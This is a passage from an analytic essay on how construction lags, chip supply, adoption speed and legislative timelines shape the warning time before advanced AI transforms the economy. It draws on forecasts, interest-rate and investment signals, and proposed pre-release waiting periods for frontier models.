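Suppose capability is the square of whichever is smaller, the quality of the algorithms (*A*) or training compute (*T*). If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because the laboratory lacks the chips to exploit the better algorithms. Doubling *T* as well would raise capability to 40,000. The real relationship is surely less strict. Researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale mainly because they had more chips every year, and if chips became scarce, they might look for a different kind.

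The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. A laboratory whose capacity grew at the same pace would wait nearly two years for a tenfold increase, which is long compared with a software takeoff of a few months. It could shorten the wait by diverting chips from serving customers, but it would lose revenue.

An acceleration could also stay narrow if AI improves mainly at problems whose answers are easy to check. Even within AI research, if two necessary steps use equal amounts of computing and AI can improve only one, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the other step too.

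### Longer waits for larger clusters

Companies face longer delays as they buy more computing. In an essay using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates how long projects at different levels of investment take from planning to use.

| What a company must do | Value of its computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
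| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip plant upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have an advanced chip plant built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in computing. OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

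Most of that five-year delay comes from an assumption about investors. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold steps, and including the extra lead time only once would add about two years. Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate because it assumes investors will expand in stages, waiting to see whether each stage pays off before funding the next. If they commit money earlier, the stages overlap and the delay shrinks. Epoch AI accepts that its estimate could be too high and that a determined government could speed up the expansion.

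So far investors have not waited much. The largest technology companies are already paying for chips and buildings to meet demand they can't yet observe, and a 2026 estimate found that world AI computing capacity was still doubling about every seven months. But the longest lead times in the table apply at $300 billion and above, which few companies had reached, and shortages of memory and grid connections would be the first signs of such a slowdown. Epoch AI seems right about the direction of the effect, but the size of the delay is little more than a guess.

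### Weak links between AI and measured output

Even a large improvement in AI might barely raise GDP. In the model mentioned earlier from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), AI raises output by only 4% by 2040. This result depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of another. If *σ* is below 1, every task is essential, and the paper sets it at 0.3.

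They first ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks make up a share *s* of GDP, output rises to

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. The last row of the table applies their formula to all the work that people do.

| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of GDP | Gain when *σ* is 0.3 | When *σ* is 0.5 | When *σ* is 0.75 |
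|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all work by people, roughly the cognitive part | One third | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| All work by people | Two thirds | 60% | 200% | 2,600% |

If *σ* is 0.3, free and unlimited labour would raise output from today's capital by only 60%. Further growth would then depend on how fast the economy could make more machines and buildings. The last column shows that the same capital could produce far more if tasks substituted for one another more easily.

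Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the slow case, machines keep improving relative to workers at the average rate for American business since 1950. Incomes in 2060 are then 13% higher than they would be with steady growth, or 15% higher in the latest version, the May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). In the fast case, all machines improve as quickly as computers have. Growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040 in the March paper and 13% in the slides, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

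In both cases, growth is delayed because people improve by only 0.5% a year at the tasks they still do. As Jones writes in the companion essay, growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The model invests a fixed 20% of output, with no construction lag or adjustment cost, so slow capital does not cause this delay, and the delays described in earlier sections would add to it.

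The slow case rests on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". When they halve the estimated rate of automation, the minimum yearly advantage of machines over workers falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The slow case is also close to the threshold for explosive growth, which occurs when Φ, a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself, is above 1. Φ is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one.

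The problem with the fast case is that it starts in 2020 with growth above 4% a year, about twice the actual US rate, so AI would first have to make machines everywhere improve much faster than they do now. Bayesian Investor, a critic who heard Jones speak, still finds this case too cautious. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. The main disagreement is over how soon AI can do the last few essential tasks, which data from earlier machines can't settle.

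### Evidence from laboratories and forecasters

The best outside evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

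Doubling the speed of progress is a large change, but it is not yet a self-sustaining acceleration. Progress that used to take four years would take two, and would keep taking two unless something raised the speed again. The estimate is also limited to well-specified tasks, and this narrow kind of capability tends to improve first.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its latest model's unusually high score to more computing and organisational investment. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. The two laboratories may measure progress differently, or AI may be helping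 one more than the other.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence than either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. METR criticised the size and wording of the staff survey and noted that people find it hard to judge AI's effect on their work. In METR's own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

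Expert forecasts vary partly because experts are forecasting different events. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 8%.

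*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts of a much broader milestone, AI outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, before the mathematical and scientific results of the autumn, so they might give earlier dates now. But the date depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches this level, and a model that proves theorems may still be a poor negotiator. AI would also have to be able to do physical work before Binder's four to five years could begin.

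### Delay by type of takeoff

| What speeds up | Main friction | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | Chips for experiments and larger training runs | Little if better algorithms are enough, and about 2 years for each tenfold increase in computing if they are not |
| Compute stock | Chip plants, memory, power and grid connections | About 2 years for a chip plant and up to 10 for a grid connection; perhaps 5 years for a trillion-dollar cluster |
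| Measured output | Tasks that still need people, and reorganisation of firms | A decade or more, if electrification is a guide; growth of 10–13% only by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fast case |
| Physical industry | Too few capital-goods industries, construction lags and consumption | 4–5 years from full automation to the first doubling |

The construction times and grid queues come from records of real projects. The two-year wait for a tenfold increase in computing comes from the estimated growth of chip capacity. Historians have documented the delay after electrification, although they disagree about its causes. Nobody has measured how much extra computing automated research would need, so the software row could be wrong in either direction. The five-year delay for a trillion-dollar cluster assumes cautious investors, and Jones and Tonetti's dates assume a value for *σ* and a future rate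 of automation. Binder's estimate combines measured data on what industries buy from one another with assumptions about robots, saving and construction lags. It also starts from full automation, and no one has measured how long it will take to get there.

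## What slow capital implies for warning time

A new AI system reaches the economy in stages. First its developer gets it working (the laboratory date), then customers can use it (the release date), and finally firms rely on it for a large share of what they produce (the embedding date).

Adjustment costs, construction lags and the work of reorganising firms mainly lengthen the gap between release and embedding. The gap before release depends on testing, regulation and commercial strategy. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. A developer can also lengthen this gap at any time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has delayed the full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones.

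Warning time runs from the date outsiders have clear evidence of a capability to the embedding date. Suppose a laboratory has a system in January 2030 and industry depends on it by January 2037. The warning time is six and a half years if the laboratory announces the system in July 2030, but only five if outsiders first learn of it in January 2032.

### How fast software spreads

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, a twelvefold rise in under three years, or a doubling about every ten months. The later figure may include people who use only OpenAI's other products, so ChatGPT may have grown a little more slowly. Almost all these people already owned the phone or computer they needed. When OpenAI changes the model behind the service, they can have the new one within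 days.

Far fewer people use AI in production. ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex had just over 35 million weekly users in September, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is equal to about 3% of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users. The 3% figure understates use at work, because many people also use the ordinary chatbot for their jobs, but even a daily user may work for a firm that has changed nothing else.

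Embedding can be very fast when a firm needs neither new equipment nor an outside customer's consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The share presumably started very small, but few factories could change how they use their main equipment that quickly.

### Two illustrative timelines

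If a developer released a system that could operate a general-purpose robot well enough for most manual work, Denain and Rivière's estimates for a sudden rise in demand suggest that makers could produce 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years later. If output then doubled every year, the number in use would pass 100 million roughly six to eight and a half years after the system's release. Robots running almost around the clock might each work as many hours as three people, so 100 million of them would do the work of about 300 million people, or 9% of the world's workers. By then robot makers would be producing about 70 million a year, not far below the car industry's annual output.

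A system that does only office work and runs on existing chips might reach 10% of its final adoption level within six months of release, because firms already have subscriptions and computers. In Levy Yeyati's two scenarios, adoption takes 4.4 or 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. If the system followed these scenarios on the usual S-shaped curve, it would reach half of its final level 2.7 or 7.8 years after release.

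| Time after release | Humanoid robots in use | Office software, share of final adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 0.1 million | 10% |
| 2 years | 1–2 million | 15–33% |
| 3 years | 2–8 million | 19–57% |
| 5 years | 9–51 million | 30–91% |

Office software may therefore take as long as robots to become fully embedded if firms are slow to reorganise. The main difference is in the first two years, when software could be doing a substantial part of its eventual work while robots were still rare. Neither adoption speed has been measured. A chip shortage could also slow the software if every firm wanted it at once.

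### The case that slow embedding buys time

If robots spread this slowly, people can learn from the first million before there are 100 million. Safety agencies can investigate accidents, insurers can work out which jobs are dangerous, and legislators can see which workers lose income. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because a government that finds a serious fault after two years has only one or two million machines to deal with and can stop factories from making more.

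Physical projects also attract attention that software updates do not. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Opponents knew where the data centres would be built and had time to object before they opened.

However, most of the change would come near the end. In the robot timeline, more than half of the first 100 million machines arrive in the final year, and they could do the work of over 4% of the world's workforce. Levy Yeyati assumes the United States can retrain 2.6% of its workforce a year. A government that waited until it saw large job losses would have used up most of its warning time.

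People also have to act on a warning, which the American government failed to do with synthetic rubber before Pearl Harbor.

### When the warning comes too late

Some harms from AI don't require new factories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). An attacker can break into a hospital's computers using chips that already exist. For such harms, the useful warning time ends when the AI system is released, or earlier if someone steals it or misuses it inside the laboratory.

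Slow capital makes some of these harms worse because it also slows the defence. Programmers can release a software fix in hours, but vaccines, masks and air filters come from factories. If AI made it easier to start an epidemic, defenders might need new production lines while the attacker needed only a small laboratory.

Laboratories can also use a system internally before anyone else knows what it can do. If it speeds up research on the next system, capability may rise substantially before release, and the public will see several advances at once. Outside evaluators with good access can narrow the gap between what laboratories know and what the public knows. METR found evidence of faster progress at Anthropic in internal data that would not have appeared in the country's productivity figures.

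Economic statistics are especially bad at detecting a change early. Suppose yearly productivity growth typically varies by about one percentage point from its average for ordinary reasons, and AI raises the average by *d* points. A rough rule is that the change stands out from the noise after

years needed = (2/d)²

An increase of half a point takes 16 years to stand out, while an increase of two points takes one year. Statisticians could therefore confirm a large acceleration quickly but might miss a moderate one for over a decade. The productivity J-curve makes detection harder, because measured productivity can fall while firms are preparing to use AI more.

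Rivalry is the strongest reason to think the timelines could shrink. A government that feared losing a war could take over car plants, guarantee sales and suspend planning rules, as the United States did in the Second World War. Even then, the first plant to make the main ingredient of synthetic rubber opened 16 months after Pearl Harbor. Rivalry could plausibly cut several years of delay to one or two, but the missing gears and transformers would still take time to make. A government that already had plants and stockpiles could move faster.

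### What builders reveal in advance

Because capital takes so long to install, firms have to reveal part of their plans years ahead.

| Signal | How far ahead it can come | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for gas turbines | About 5 years | Buyers may order early and cancel later |
| Orders for transformers | 2–3 years | Other industries need them too |
| Permit applications for a large American chip plant | About 3 years before it opens | Firms may apply for sites they never use |
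| Leases and power contracts | Often 1–3 years | Companies disclose only some of the terms |
| Share prices and interest rates | Potentially decades | Many other things move them |

Wachter and Wachter use several such commitments to estimate spending in 2027. The value of Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion to $155 billion to $197 billion in successive disclosures. Amazon had contracts to supply computing on Amazon's own AI chips, with 2 gigawatts for OpenAI and 5 gigawatts for Anthropic. Such contracts are better evidence than speeches about AI's potential because breaking them costs money.

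For robots, the most useful early sign might be orders for precision reducers, the scarce gears in their joints. A manufacturer planning to make ten million robots would have to secure reducers long before it shipped the robots. An equally large jump in software capability might produce no new orders, because the improved software could run on chips companies had already bought.

### What interest rates might show

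*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone. Either expectation gives people less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

In the simplest version,

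r = ρ + g/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *ρ* measures people's impatience, and *σ* measures how willing they are to move consumption between years. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A yearly risk of extinction adds to *ρ*.

Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year inflation-linked American government bonds at 2.7%. By this formula, investors would expect growth of only 1.7% a year. In the essay that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that long-term rates were low either because transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or because markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

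A third possibility is that investors are uncertain about the future, whereas the formula describes people who are certain. Investors may see some chance that they will be either immensely rich or dead by the time a bond matures, which would make its payment almost worthless to them. The table shows the most that this chance could add to the bond's yearly yield.

| Chance of such an outcome before the bond matures | Effect on a 10-year bond | Effect on a 30-year bond |
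|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 10% chance of explosive growth within 30 years would therefore be very hard to detect among the other influences on interest rates. A 2.7% yield is strong evidence that investors do not consider such growth certain, but weak evidence that they rule it out.

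Chow and colleagues support their argument with data on inflation-linked bonds and economists' forecasts. When people expected faster growth, long-term real rates were higher, and higher rates also predicted faster growth later. But those data come from economies whose growth changed by a few percentage points at most. The paper also sets out several exceptions:

- Greater uncertainty about future income can make people save more, which lowers rates.
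- If people care mainly about their income relative to others, general enrichment gives them little reason to save less.
- New goods could keep extra money valuable even for the very rich.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that people's incentive to save depends on the kind of economic growth. They would have more reason to save if growth came from treatments they would pay almost anything for than if it came from producing far more of what the economy already makes.

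Recent evidence does not fit the simple prediction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines American government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

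One explanation is that investors became more pessimistic about consumption or less worried about extreme outcomes. Another is that AI's gains go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of them in safe bonds. Investors might also expect AI to improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data.

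Estimates of America's underlying real interest rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it is hard to treat this rise as the predicted AI warning signal. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) adds up the changes in these estimates over the three days around each important piece of AI news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over those days, so AI news does not explain the rise, though investors may have learned about AI gradually between those dates.

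Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth can raise future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and fear of extinction would lower share prices. Prices could therefore rise because investors expect more growth or because they see less danger.

### What investment reveals

Wachter and Wachter instead count capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. They put the 2027 figure at an estimated $1,090 billion, about 3.4% of American GDP.

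They then calculate how large a productivity boom would make this spending worthwhile. If $155 billion a year only replaced worn-out capital, and a quarter of the stock wore out each year, the companies started with capital worth $620 billion. If a boom multiplies the amount they want by *B*, and they reach the new level in the first year, their spending over four years is

620 × (0.25 + B − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × B)

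The first year covers ordinary replacement and the expansion, and the next three cover replacement of the larger stock. Spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, so *B* is about 2.7. In the model, the AI sector's productivity rises by the same factor.

The assumed chance of another boom of the same size is 50% in each of 2028 and 2029. AI then raises GDP by about 5% in total if neither boom happens, 20% if one does and 58% if both do. The 50% represents great uncertainty and does not come from company data, so the three outcomes are better read as illustrations than as a forecast.

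The calculation assumes that companies reach their ideal capital stock at once, so it leaves out adjustment costs. Wachter and Wachter estimate that *B* would be between 3.4 and 5.0 if companies instead caught up at the end of the period, which is closer to what happened. Their estimate also excludes xAI and smaller cloud companies, whose spending would raise it further.

Even a correct estimate would measure only what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter give three reasons why those beliefs could be wrong. The spending could be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s. Companies could be backing the wrong technology. Or each company could be responding reasonably to its rivals while together they build too much. Higher chip and memory prices also account for some of the increase in spending.

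Investment has one advantage over interest rates as a warning sign, because a company that has seen an unreleased model do something remarkable may order more computing before it tells the public. Outsiders can't easily tell such an order from one driven by ordinary optimism, but a sudden rise in orders from the best-informed companies would be a good reason to ask what they know.

### How long governments take

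| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before a new frontier model helps build its successors | 14 days |
| The wait Amodei proposes for the industry | 60–90 days at first |
| America's CHIPS Act, from first bill in 2020 to law in 2022 | 26 months |
| The European Union's AI Act, from proposal in 2021 to entry into force in 2024 | 3 years and 3 months |
| An average American environmental impact statement, 2010–2018 | 4.5 years |

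If a legislature began work when an AI system capable of controlling robots was released, it could pass an ordinary law while robots were still uncommon. With office software, up to half of the eventual adoption might happen before the law passed. A law that took three years would come far too late for a cyberattack in the first month after release.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation covering the period before a model's release. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also impose a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

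The wait would delay a step that slow capital barely delays, because a laboratory can run a new model on chips it already owns. Like a construction lag, the wait would recur with each generation. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI, which was only slightly worse.

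Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reaches similar figures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both these results and Gould and Bostock's come from the same group's modelling, so they do not independently confirm each other. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one, and he stresses that the uncertainty in his estimates is large.

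Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. But Amodei wrote in his November essay, as The Straits Times reports, that the delay freed staff for security work and helped them find and fix more than 18,000 problems in internal systems. A short delay can therefore be useful even if it barely changes when a capability arrives.

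Two or three months would be enough time to run many safety tests but far too little to write and pass a law in response to the results. The delay would give the public useful warning only if evaluators could report what they found and an agency already had the power to extend it.
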